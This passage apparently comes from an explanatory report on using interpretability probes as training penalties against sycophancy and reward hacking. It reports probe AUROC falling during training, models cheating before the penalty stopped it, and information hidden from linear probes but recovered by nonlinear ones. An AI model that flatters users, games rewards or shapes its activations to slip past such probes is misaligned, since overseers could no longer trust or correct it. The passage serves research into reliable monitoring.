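Fel and colleagues report that the penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before this stage while preserving almost all the improvement on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer when the user objected. A model that ignored every objection would also do well on this measure, as it would in Genadi and colleagues' steering tests.

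The original direction became a worse probe during training, as its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the share of positive cases caught at a strict threshold, with a 1% false positive rate, would fall from about 73% to 41%. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the classes perfectly.

The loss can be larger when training can lower the penalty by changing the activations directly. In Fel and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, this made the original probe work much less well even though the model stopped cheating, but a refitted linear probe worked again. Refitting a linear probe isn't always enough. In an image classifier, they used an established method to remove information about the background from one layer's activations. A refitted linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but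 a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. The article appeared in TIME, which discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns the magazine, is an investor in Goodfire.

Refitting or retesting a probe requires labelled examples from the trained model, and successful training makes examples of the trait rare. If a model gives in to users in one conversation in a thousand, a researcher needs about 100,000 conversations to collect 100 sycophantic replies. Writing the replies for the model is quicker, but then the probe may detect text that the model would no longer produce.
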